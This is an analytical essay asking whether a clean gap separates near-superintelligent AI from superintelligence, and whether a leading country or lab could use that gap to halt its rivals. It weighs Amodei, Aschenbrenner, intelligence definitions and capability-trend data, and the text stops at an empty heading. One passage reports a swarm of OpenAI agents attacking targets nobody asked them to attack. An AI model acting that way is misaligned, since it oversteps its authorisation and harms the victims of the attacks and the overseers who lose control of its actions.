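# Is there a clean gap between highly capable AI and superintelligence, and could a leader use it to stop rivals?

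## The claim that a leader could stop its rivals

The lead argument holds that the first country or company to reach a certain level of AI could stop everyone else from reaching superintelligence. If that is right, a lead of a few months or years would decide who controls the technology for a very long time. Most people who make the argument have the United States and China in mind, and they use it to support keeping advanced chips out of China. Critics reply that a short lead would decide little if AI improves in small steps, because the follower's systems would be nearly as strong as the leader's by the time the leader reached that level.

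Writers use the central terms loosely. Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI about as capable as a typical person across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence means AI that outperforms even large, well-organised groups of human experts on nearly all cognitive tasks. A superintelligent system would outperform a chemical company's whole research division, not only the best chemist alive, and would do the same in nearly every other field. There is a wide range of capability between AGI and superintelligence. Near-superintelligent systems, at the top of that range, match or exceed top experts in many fields but fall short of superintelligence. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run the model, so a rival can reach any of these levels by stealing weights as well as by doing its own research.

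Lead time is how long the follower needs to reach the leader's present level. Eight months of lead time might mean a trivial or an enormous difference in what the two sides' systems can do today, depending on how fast AI is improving.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The United States has been the strongest military power for decades without coming near that level. The argument that a leader could stop its rivals requires only the power to halt their AI projects, which is less in principle. It is hard to tell how much less, because a nuclear-armed state that thinks its survival depends on its AI programme will not give up the programme unless it faces something close to overwhelming force.

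### From a temporary lead to a lasting one

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a cautious version of the case in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model, and people were asking whether American limits on chip sales still served any purpose. Amodei thought they did. According to extracts in *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a post on the forum LessWrong, he expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" most likely in 2026 or 2027, and expected it to take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He argued that if China could not get the chips, only the US and its allies would have such models, and the world would be "unipolar" for at least a while.

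The argument depends on the next step, which Amodei hedged. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* reproduced the passage, in which he said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last. But he saw "at least the possibility" that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage", because AI can help make smarter AI. The LessWrong post singled out this passage as the one thing that seemed wrong.

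Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had made a far stronger, military version of the case in 2024. He describes superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human one, who make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares the advantage this would give to that of the US-led coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, which had no real advantage in numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and, by his figures, lost 31 tanks while destroying more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive, even against a nuclear power. Better sensors would find the submarines, swarms of tiny drones would sabotage the launchers, and cheap interceptors would shoot down any missiles that were still launched. He wrote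 that a couple of years of lead "would mean complete dominance", and that if AI research speeds itself up enough, "a lead of mere months could be decisive".

Aschenbrenner also argued that the United States should use its lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world. He compared this to the American offer of peaceful nuclear technology to countries that agreed not to build bombs, with American military power behind the offer. Of the two men, only he comes close to saying outright that the leader could stop its rivals.

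Anthropic has stayed closer to Amodei's hedged version. Its *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argued that tighter chip controls, together with a crackdown on Chinese firms that copy American models by training on their outputs, might "lock in a 12-24 month lead". More chips would allow more experiments, which would produce better algorithms, and better models would help build their successors, until the advantage in chips became "a durable lead in AI itself". Even in the paper's favourable scenario, Chinese labs match in 2029 or 2030 what American labs release in 2028. Anthropic also objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good, whereas the lead it describes would have to be defended.

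Amodei's position has since changed, though hardly at all on China. In September 2026, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. The other was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He argued that a coordinated slowdown need not end the United States' lead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, reports Amodei's condition that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, since China would be able "to militarily dominate democracies" if it took the lead. Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment for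 making them. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that China's commerce ministry took this as further proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony".

Two months later, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called a pause infeasible and undesirable and repeated that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He wants coordination with China on safety, continued export controls, and American legislation that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself.

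In January 2025 Amodei wanted the lead to compound, and by the autumn of 2026 he also wanted to use some of it for safety. Aschenbrenner had wanted both from the start, and imagined giving up six months of the lead when progress was fastest. The two uses compete, because time the leader spends on caution is no longer available for dealing with a rival. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve the next one, and is delaying the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In May Anthropic had put the American lead at "at least several months", while warning that such estimates are uncertain. A 90-day wait that China did not match would use up a good part of that lead.

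Amodei argues that the US has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to restrain China, and Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this view in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The claim about precautions seems plausible, but the argument doesn't show whether the same advantage would be enough to stop China.

### The objection

A student of international relations, replying to both men in early 2025, disputed the claim that a temporary lead could become a durable one. The critic argued that this would require a "clear disjunction" between highly capable AI and superintelligence, so that the United States might cross it first and then keep superintelligence from spreading to anyone else. Without that gap, American superintelligent systems would face Chinese systems just short of that level. It is unclear whether the American side would win, because that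 depends on several unknowns, such as how an AI system fares against a slightly weaker one. The critic added that an authoritarian state with a near-superintelligent system might still be able to cause many of the harms that the lead was meant to prevent.

The critic is very uncertain whether the break exists and welcomes corrections from people with more technical knowledge. The critic also concedes that, if the break is real, the world may be approaching a moment when it is clearly better for the United States to win than for China to. But the critic worries that any sign of such a break would set off an all-out race and leave the winner very little time. Alliances, trade and international institutions work slowly, so a leader in a hurry would have little to use except military threats.

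The word "only" in this objection looks too strong. Amodei's argument does not mention a break, and he has described the growth of AI's abilities as smooth. Anthropic likewise relies on scaling laws, which describe how models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. Both are counting on a lead to compound, which it can in principle do even when abilities grow smoothly. Still, the critic is right that the argument is incomplete, because compounding explains how the leader might get further ahead but not how a larger lead would let it stop a rival.

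### The premises

Neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner sets the argument out in steps. Written out in full, the strong version needs five:

1. A threshold exists: at some level of AI, what its owner can do to others changes sharply.
2. The leader crosses the threshold well before anyone else.
3. Crossing it gives the leader power over rivals who are just below it, and not only over those far behind.
4. That power is enough to stop those rivals from crossing.
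5. The leader uses the power in time.

Amodei's 2025 essay is mostly about crossing the gap early. He argues that if China is denied the chips, only the US and its allies will have the best models. He says much less about how better models would give a country power over a rival. Bauschard presses him on this point, while agreeing that the US cannot simply stop while China goes on. A lead in one area may not extend to others, since the country with the best model on mathematics problems may have fewer robots in its factories or weaker cyber defences than its rival. On this view, the lead that counts is a concrete difference in what one side can do to the other, such as an attack that the victim cannot detect, counter or recover from, and that still works after the next model release.

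Aschenbrenner describes how a leader could overpower its rivals, using drones and hunting down their submarines. He compares this to the Gulf War, but Iraq in 1991 was decades behind the coalition, and his argument has to work against a rival only one or two years behind. It therefore relies on his claim that superintelligent researchers would make so much progress in a year that a short lead would be worth decades of ordinary progress. If AI-driven research turns out slower than he expects, a two-year lead would be worth something like two years of ordinary progress, and the Gulf War would be the wrong comparison.

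A leader could also win a war without ending its rival's programme. The coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait but left the Iraqi government in place. The critic cites Afghanistan, where the United States had far better technology in every domain, spent $2.3 trillion, and withdrew in 2021 as the Taliban returned to power. Most wars are limited wars, in which a government commits only a fraction of its strength, so even a leader able to stop a rival might not commit enough of its strength to do it. This argument is weaker if leaders come to see the contest as a matter of survival, as Aschenbrenner thinks they should. The critic accepts that better technology would be critical in a total war.

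The argument requires all five premises to be true. If someone gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The 80% figure is invented, but it shows how someone can find every premise likely and the conclusion unlikely.

### What a "clean gap" can mean

People on both sides of the debate speak of a gap between very capable AI and superintelligence, and they can mean a gap in capability, time or strategic power.

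Suppose first that there is a break in capability, so that AI goes from near-superintelligent to superintelligent without any systems in between.

If there were no river and the last five kilometres ran steeply downhill, both riders would still cover every metre of the road, but neither would spend long on any part of it. That would be a clean gap in time. AI has already gone through a mild version of this. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that four years ago models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now write most of the code the big AI companies run on. There were plenty of intermediate models, but they did not stay current for long.

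Finally, there is a break in strategic power if the first developer to reach superintelligence can stop its rivals from reaching it. This could happen even if AI capability rises steadily, with no gap before superintelligence, and the second developer is only slightly behind.

A sudden jump in capability does not necessarily let the leader stop its rivals, who could make the same jump soon after. In a policy paper, Anthropic treats Claude Mythos Preview, a model it gave to selected partners in April 2026, as a sudden step up in capability. With its help, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and a Chinese analyst compared it to an automatic Gatling gun facing people who were still sharpening swords. Even if this was a jump, it gave nobody the power to halt Chinese AI development, and the paper is largely about how close behind the Chinese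 labs are.

Fast progress does not imply a barrier that keeps rivals from following. A follower six months behind that later goes through the same period of fast progress at the same pace will still reach the same level six months after the leader. Fast progress makes the leader's advantage larger while it lasts, but doesn't give the leader more time to use it. Some of what stopping a rival might involve, such as building drones or finding hidden data centres, could take months however capable the software is.

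Even if capability improves gradually, its effects can change abruptly. Aschenbrenner himself says that nothing about the coalition's technology in the 1991 Gulf War was godlike. It had guided munitions, early stealth aircraft and tank sights that could see further at night, and together these ordinary improvements produced a lopsided victory. An even smaller improvement could undermine nuclear deterrence. A state that can track nine of a rival's ten missile submarines still has to fear retaliation from the tenth. If its tracking improves slightly and it can follow that one too, the rival loses its ability to retaliate from the sea.

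The lead argument could therefore survive even if the critic is right to doubt that there is a clean gap in capability. It requires a point at which the leader becomes able to stop its rivals. A sudden jump or rapid improvement in capability would make such a point more likely, but neither is strictly required. That point also need not be where AI first meets the definition of superintelligence. The systems Amodei had in mind in 2025, smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, would not clearly meet that definition. If near-superintelligent systems are already good enough at hacking to cripple another country's data centres, the leader could act before it has superintelligence, and a follower a few months behind could soon do the same to the leader.

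## Whether intelligence has a threshold between expert level and superintelligence

The critic questioned whether AI capability can jump from near-superintelligent to superintelligent without passing through anything in between. Nobody has yet seen a system become superintelligent, so people who expect such a jump mostly argue from theory. Some start from definitions of intelligence, and others from the one great jump in intelligence that they think has already happened, between apes and humans.

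### A scale for every possible agent

The best-known attempt to put all possible minds on one scale comes from two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that an agent can observe, act on and collect rewards from, so a maze, a chess game and a job all count. They then turn the definition into a formula:

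$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the intelligence of the agent $\pi$, $\mu$ is a single environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes $\mu$. The formula multiplies each environment's expected reward by the weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ and adds up the results over all environments in $E$. Simple environments count more because each extra bit of description halves the weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one thousandth, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one millionth.

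Scores on this scale depend heavily on breadth. IBM's Deep Blue computer plays chess superbly but does badly at almost everything else, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, has the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment it might be in and always picks the action with the highest expected reward.

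No point on the scale of intelligence scores marks where superintelligence begins. In *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence*, Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) proved that any two agents can be combined into a third whose score is a weighted average of theirs. The third agent behaves as if it had randomly chosen at the start which of the two to be, and the odds of each choice are the weights. If an expert-level system scored 0.3 and a superintelligent one 0.7 (invented figures), a mixture with even odds would score 0.5, and other odds would give every other score in between. The scale therefore has no gap between scores that agents can reach.

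This result is weaker than it sounds, because on any given occasion the even mixture acts like either the expert-level system or the superintelligent one, never like something in between. The theorem shows that a system could exist at every point on the scale, but not that researchers would build systems of middling ability on their way up. A company could still go from 0.3 to 0.7 in one release.

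The scale also hides differences that would matter to a strategist. A full description of the job of running a chemical company would be very long, and even a 1,000-bit description would have a weight of only about 1 in 10³⁰¹. One system could therefore be vastly better than another at running companies, or wars, and have almost the same score. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length, a choice that Alexander and colleagues call highly nontrivial. Legg and Hutter argue that it matters little because a translator of fixed length can convert programs from one language to another, but a 100-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of up to 2¹⁰⁰. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Legg and Hutter's justification for the weights, which is Occam's razor, the preference for simpler hypotheses.

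Nobody can calculate a real system's score exactly. A computer can only get closer to the true value with ever more work, which is why Legg and Veness (2011) say in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that building a practical test from the measure isn't straightforward. The measure is fair evidence that the idea of general intelligence has no built-in threshold, but we can learn very little from it about how real systems will improve.

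### How Google DeepMind defines superintelligence

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a long report on superintelligence that Google DeepMind first published in June 2026. The report uses their 2007 measure as a loose guide. Because that measure makes intelligence a continuum, Genewein and colleagues see no need to set a precise threshold for either AGI or superintelligence. As in the definition given earlier, a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts. But they also want it to be a "clear step change" above AGI, and they illustrate the size of that step with an imagined contest.

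The human side of the comparison consists of tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. They coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge available in 2010. A superintelligence would reliably beat them in a tenth of the time or less. If there were 20,000 experts, it would have to do better in one year than they could in 200,000 person-years of work.

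Fixing the standard of human performance at 2010 stops it from rising as people gain better tools and textbooks. Without a fixed date, people could, in the extreme case, match a superintelligence at any task by building one themselves and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once a large group of humans could no longer improve on its results by working with it. They decided against this, partly because it suggests that people would be obsolete, even though such a system would still need people to direct it towards anything they found worthwhile.

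Experts from 2010 are a sensible fixed standard for DeepMind's definition, but a rival's scientists would have the technology of the day, including their own near-superintelligent AI. A system could beat 20,000 experts equipped as in 2010 and still struggle against 20,000 experts whose AI is one generation behind it. Meeting the definition therefore doesn't establish that the leader has power over rivals just below the threshold.

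Superintelligence can be a step change from expert-level AI and still lie on a continuum with it, because a long distance is not a break. Suppose we rated AI systems by the number of experts whose ten years of work they could beat in one year. Going from one expert to 20,000 takes a little over 14 doublings, and each doubling could be a model that some company builds and sells. There would be a break in capability if nobody could build the models in the middle, so that the first system to beat 100 experts also beat 20,000. The definition allows either possibility.

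Genewein and colleagues think a system that matched human experts across a broad set of tasks, but did not exceed them, would arguably be a form of superintelligence, somewhere between AGI and superintelligence in their sense. They draw no finer distinctions within that range because their report doesn't need them, but the lead argument does, since the leader and a close follower would both be somewhere within it.

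They use the phrase "step change" again for a future with millions or billions of copies of a human-level system, each running orders of magnitude faster than before. They find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence, even if no single copy were above human level. That seems right, but it isn't a break either, because a developer adds copies as it adds chips and will have run half a million copies some time before it runs a million. Genewein and colleagues treat how a group's ability rises with its size as an open question.

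A leader might also fail to notice that it had built a superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues point out that everyday tasks would not reveal one, no benchmark yet measures general ability above the human level, and a test against an organisation of experts over several years would be impractical. This is a problem for the argument that a leader could stop its rivals, which requires the leader to use its power in time.

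### Levels of AGI

An earlier framework from the same company, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023), does define explicit levels, by comparing AI with adults who have the relevant skill. A "competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on most cognitive tasks, an "expert" one the 90th and an "exceptional" one the 99th. Superintelligence, the top level, outperforms 100% of humans.

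The step from 99% to 100% can cover a very wide range of ability. If a million people have a skill, 10,000 of them are above the 99th percentile, from strong professionals to the best person alive. Percentiles don't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone, so a system slightly better than the best living mathematician belongs to the same level as one that could do a century of mathematics overnight.

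Morris and colleagues (2023) define superintelligence by comparing AI with individuals, whereas Genewein and colleagues (2026) compare it with whole organisations. A system slightly better than every individual at everything would meet the first definition but not the second. If researchers at a single company can move the threshold that far, it is probably a convention rather than a natural boundary.

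Other researchers have mostly asked for more gradations. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that the framework treats generality as yes or no, and they propose five levels instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the framework has no single threshold for AGI and that its link between percentiles and levels needs more detail.

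Morris and colleagues mention two ways progress might be less smooth. First, a system able to learn new skills might reach the next level faster, which would shorten the time between levels without creating a break in capability. Second, a superintelligence might have abilities that no human has, such as decoding thoughts from brain signals or communicating with animals, which would be a difference in kind. But these abilities could arrive separately and before superintelligence. The early work they cite on decoding brain signals dates from 2023 or earlier, when they placed the best chatbots at the lowest level of AGI.

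### Two systems and 100 tasks

Morris and colleagues also decline to say what share of tasks a system must master to earn a level. They expect it to be very high but probably below 100%. A system's level can depend heavily on the share chosen.

Suppose human experts score 50 points on each of 100 tasks. System A scores 90 points on 95 tasks and 10 points on the other five. System B scores 60 points on 40 tasks and 50 points, the same as the experts, on the other 60 tasks.

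| Test | System A | System B | Which is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than experts on most tasks | Yes, on 95 | No, on only 40 | A |
| Worse than experts on none | No, worse on 5 | Yes | B |
| Average score | 86 | 54 | A |
| Lowest score | 10 | 50 | B |

Researchers have proposed scales of both sorts. Morris and colleagues judge systems by their performance on most tasks, which favours A. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) sets a threshold for every family of tasks and counts a system's worst result within each family, which favours B. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) combines ten scores in a geometric mean, which lowers the scores of uneven systems more than an ordinary average does. A geometric mean of the 100 task scores would still put A ahead, by about 81 to 54, but a zero on even one task would reduce A's overall score to zero.

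Real systems look more like A. Genewein and colleagues expect abilities to stay uneven, and say that the first AGI will already be superhuman at many tasks. When abilities are uneven, the choice of test can change the date of superintelligence by years. If a system starts out behind the experts on all 100 tasks and overtakes them on one more each month, it passes a test of being better on most tasks in month 51. It doesn't pass a test of being worse on none until month 100, more than four years later. Each test gives a single month in which the system becomes superintelligent, even though it improves at the same pace throughout.

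Which tasks the system is bad at matters more for the lead argument. If A's five weak tasks included breaking into well-defended computer networks, A would be a poor tool for a cyberattack on a rival's AI project, however high its average.

### Speed, numbers and quality

Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 5*, written for a reading group on Bostrom's 2014 book, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice can't do at all, though it isn't necessarily faster at the work they can do.

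Speed and the number of copies can both increase gradually. A developer whose systems think 1,000 times as fast as a person will usually have had systems that think 500 times as fast, and it can add copies one at a time. Extra copies help less with some tasks than with others. In Grace's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times as fast, while ten people searching in parallel would be only a bit quicker than one. Neither speed nor numbers gives any obvious reason to expect a threshold, so if there is one, it is probably in quality.

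Bostrom also thinks that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the other two, so all three could accomplish the same things given enough time, even though they differ in what they can do directly. If that's true, a rival with only fast, human-level AI could eventually do whatever the leader can, and the leader would have to stop it before its systems build better ones.

### From apes to humans

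The usual argument for a break in quality compares apes with humans. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2009), a short essay that predates the book, attributes humanity's dominance to the ingenuity of its brains rather than to muscles or teeth. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's and has much the same general structure. Yet humans have science and cities, and the survival of chimpanzees now depends largely on what humans decide. If a modest change in the brain made that much difference, another modest change somewhere above the human level might do the same, leaving near-superintelligent systems far behind superintelligence, much as chimpanzees are far behind humans.

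But evolution didn't jump from one to the other. The two lineages separated more than six million years ago, and species with intermediate brains and tools lived for much of the time since. The gap looks clean today because those species all died out. This supports the critic on capability, but it might not reassure a follower in an AI race. If the more capable species helped drive the others to extinction, which is disputed, then a steady rise in capability led to something like a break in strategic power.

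Much of humanity's power also came long after its brains had reached their present size. Genewein and colleagues attribute the recent growth of human abilities mainly to culture and the division of labour, because genetic evolution is slow. They remark that Einstein could not have derived general relativity if he had also had to farm or hunt for food. The important change in the brain may have been whatever let people build on each other's knowledge, which then took many thousands of years to accumulate. Developers already train AI on that knowledge, and a near-superintelligent system would be past this particular threshold.

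The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whose review of Bostrom's book appears in Grace's *Superintelligence 8*, questions whether a large gain in intelligence has to bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He points out that the much larger growth in brains before humans appeared had no such effect. For example, elephants have far bigger brains than mice but don't dominate the world.

*Takeoff speeds*, a 2018 essay by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, gives what is probably the best reply. Evolution selected chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing, which requires abilities that only partly overlap with those needed for science and technology. Simple changes to a chimpanzee's brain might well have made it much better at inventing things, but until late in evolution there was little selection for such changes. Inventive ability improved quickly once selection favoured it. AI companies,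 by contrast, try to make every model more useful than the last, so they are likely to have found the easy improvements already and to keep progressing in fairly small steps.

Christiano's reply depends on whether companies are training for every ability that matters. If superintelligence requires an ability that no developer knows how to train or measure, that ability could lag behind the others, as invention did in apes, and make a large difference once someone learns how to produce it.

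One candidate for such an ability is forming fundamentally new concepts. Genewein and colleagues discuss an "abstraction barrier", a hypothesis from their co-author Alexander Lerchner that systems trained on human ideas may be unable to form such concepts. They think a modern model trained on just as much text, but only on scientific knowledge from before Newton, would be highly unlikely to get to general relativity without calculus or the idea of universal gravitation. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar test in 2025: give an AI only what Einstein knew in the early 1900s, and see whether it comes up with general relativity. He said that AI clearly could not do this at the time.

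AI's record since then doesn't settle the matter. Genewein and colleagues list several results from 2026, including OpenAI's proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. The result is extraordinary, but mathematicians had supplied the concepts used to state the problem. Genewein and colleagues think AI's achievements so far have mostly been new work within frameworks that people provided.

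Even if the barrier is real, getting past it might not produce a sudden change, because people would have to test new concepts in physics or biology with experiments, which take time. Genewein and colleagues also think that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent even if no single system gets past the barrier.

### Problems that more minds cannot solve

Another argument for a threshold does not depend on evolution. No number of chimpanzees would discover calculus, however long they worked on it, and some problems may likewise be beyond any number of expert-level minds.

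Genewein and colleagues mention a class of mathematical problems on which extra computing power helps little. Suppose a solution consists of a series of yes-or-no choices, and the only known method is to try every combination. Each additional choice doubles the work, so a thousand times as many workers could handle only about ten more choices in the same time. But a single mind that found a better method might solve the problem within a day.

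The history of science may offer some support. A commenter on *Superintelligence 5* went through four lists of significant advances and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, which would mean the extra scientists added almost nothing to the total, and blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't keep up with one another's work. Others replied that the easy discoveries had come first. One had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, and said that simple measurements had once been enough for a Nobel Prize but each new experiment was harder than the last. Both explanations fit the figures, so we can't tell from them whether a large number of AI researchers would run into the same limit.

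Some problems can almost certainly be solved only by a better mind. But a break between near-superintelligence and superintelligence would require many of them to become solvable at about the same level of ability. Suppose there are 1,000 such problems, each impossible below some level of ability and easy above it. If those levels are spread out, each new model solves a few more, and the total rises gradually even though each problem becomes solvable suddenly. The total jumps only if a single ability makes most of them solvable.

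Using a discovery is also much easier than making it. Inventing calculus took Newton and Leibniz, but students now learn it in a year. A rival with near-superintelligent AI might make good use of a superintelligent system's discoveries once it learned of them, even if it could never have made them itself.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that a superintelligence could have a higher kind of understanding than people have. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he starts from the fact that any universal computer can carry out every computation that any other computer can, if it has enough time and memory. He argues that people are "universal explainers" in a similar sense, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people can use computers to improve their own speed and memory. If Deutsch is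 right, quality superintelligence in the strong sense is impossible, and the comparison with chimpanzees fails because chimpanzees are not universal explainers.

The step from universal computers to universal explainers is a conjecture. Even if it's true, it concerns what minds can do with unlimited time. A person could carry out a chess program's instructions by hand, but at one step per second, a billion steps would take almost 32 years. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence partly by speed, requiring it to beat its human opponents in a tenth of the time or less. A machine with no deeper kind of understanding than ours could meet that definition through speed and numbers alone.

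Deutsch does believe in a sharp threshold, but he puts it lower, at the first true AGI. He thinks that systems tend to become universal in a jump, after a small change to something much less powerful, and he expects AGI to arrive this way. On his view, AI that only imitates people, however well, isn't partway there. If AI companies have already made that jump, or make it before their systems reach the top of the expert range, then the only differences left between the top of that range and superintelligence are speed and memory. A follower is in more danger if both sides have systems that match top experts in many fields but can't create new explanations, and the leader then finds out how to build one that can.

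## What capability measurements show about jumps

Researchers have tracked AI progress for long enough that a clean gap might show up in their data. A gap in capability would appear as a jump, with one model scoring far above the trend set by earlier models. A gap in time would appear as a bend, where the trend stays continuous but becomes much steeper. Three widely used measures of general progress have all bent since 2024. There is less evidence of jumps, and the best of it concerns a single ability.

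### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single test is a poor way to identify a jump or a plateau in AI capability. Understanding AI, a newsletter, tracks scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns 25%. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The exam itself had a lot to do with both the enormous jump and the plateau that followed. Most of the questions were too hard for the early models, while the later ones had little room to improve, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors and a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating.

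The research group Epoch AI gets around this by combining many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses item response theory, a method that puts models and tests on the same scale, as the reference page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains. In its basic form, the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. Epoch can estimate a model's capability from whatever tests it has taken, so harder tests can take over as older ones wear out. The units are arbitrary. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from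 August 2025, at 150.

Epoch AI estimates the frontier trend at 16.6 points a year, as Ivanov reports in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*. The largest departure from trend is a bend in April 2024, when the best score began growing 90% faster, by Epoch's estimate. Epoch notes that this roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering.

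The bend came at different times for different companies. In late 2026, the writer nostalgebraist pointed out on a running page of short posts, *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), that the 2024 speed-up was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no speed-up in 2024 but show one of about the same size in late 2025. Each company doubled its pace once, and nostalgebraist suspects that both did so because of large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, a company that adopts a new method late can still get its full benefit.

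The index could reveal a big jump, but Epoch's range of uncertainty for GPT-5.2 runs from 149 to 157, which is almost six months of progress at 16.6 points a year. A new model could therefore be several months ahead of the trend without anyone being sure of it. Later models would settle the question, but only after a wait. Epoch's analysis of the 2024 bend, for example, uses scores that run to December 2025.

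Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, with hundreds of mostly private tests. Its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to *Epoch AI*, another reference page. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published a graph of Anthropic's scores in November 2026. After redrawing the graph in several ways, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, suggested that the scores fit a substantial jump at Claude Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. This is the nearest thing to a jump in a general measure, but it rests on a handful of models, and dprkay had to guess which ones belonged to the Mythos family because METR had left some unnamed.

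### Time horizons

METR's own measure is in units of human working time, which are easier to picture. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the staff pay skilled professionals to attempt each task and average the times of those who succeed. They then run the model six times on every task, fit a curve for its chance of success against the human time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results.

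A two-hour horizon refers to how long the work would take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. METR compares the model to a new hire or a freelancer who knows nothing about the project, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours.

The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote in March 2026 that time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a faster recent doubling time of four months. Epoch dates the acceleration in this measure to October 2024 and estimates it at 40%.

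The change that looks most like a jump came in early 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12. With a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have grown to just under eight hours. But *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, so its horizon could have been barely longer than Opus 4.5's or more than ten times as long.

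The interval was so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. METR (2026) acknowledged in a progress report that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, and by May 2026 its staff were warning that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some that call for judgment. According to Newsroom America, some abilities were still improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so a horizon measured on checkable tasks could rise sharply while the ability to choose a good research direction barely improves.

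### Pretraining loss

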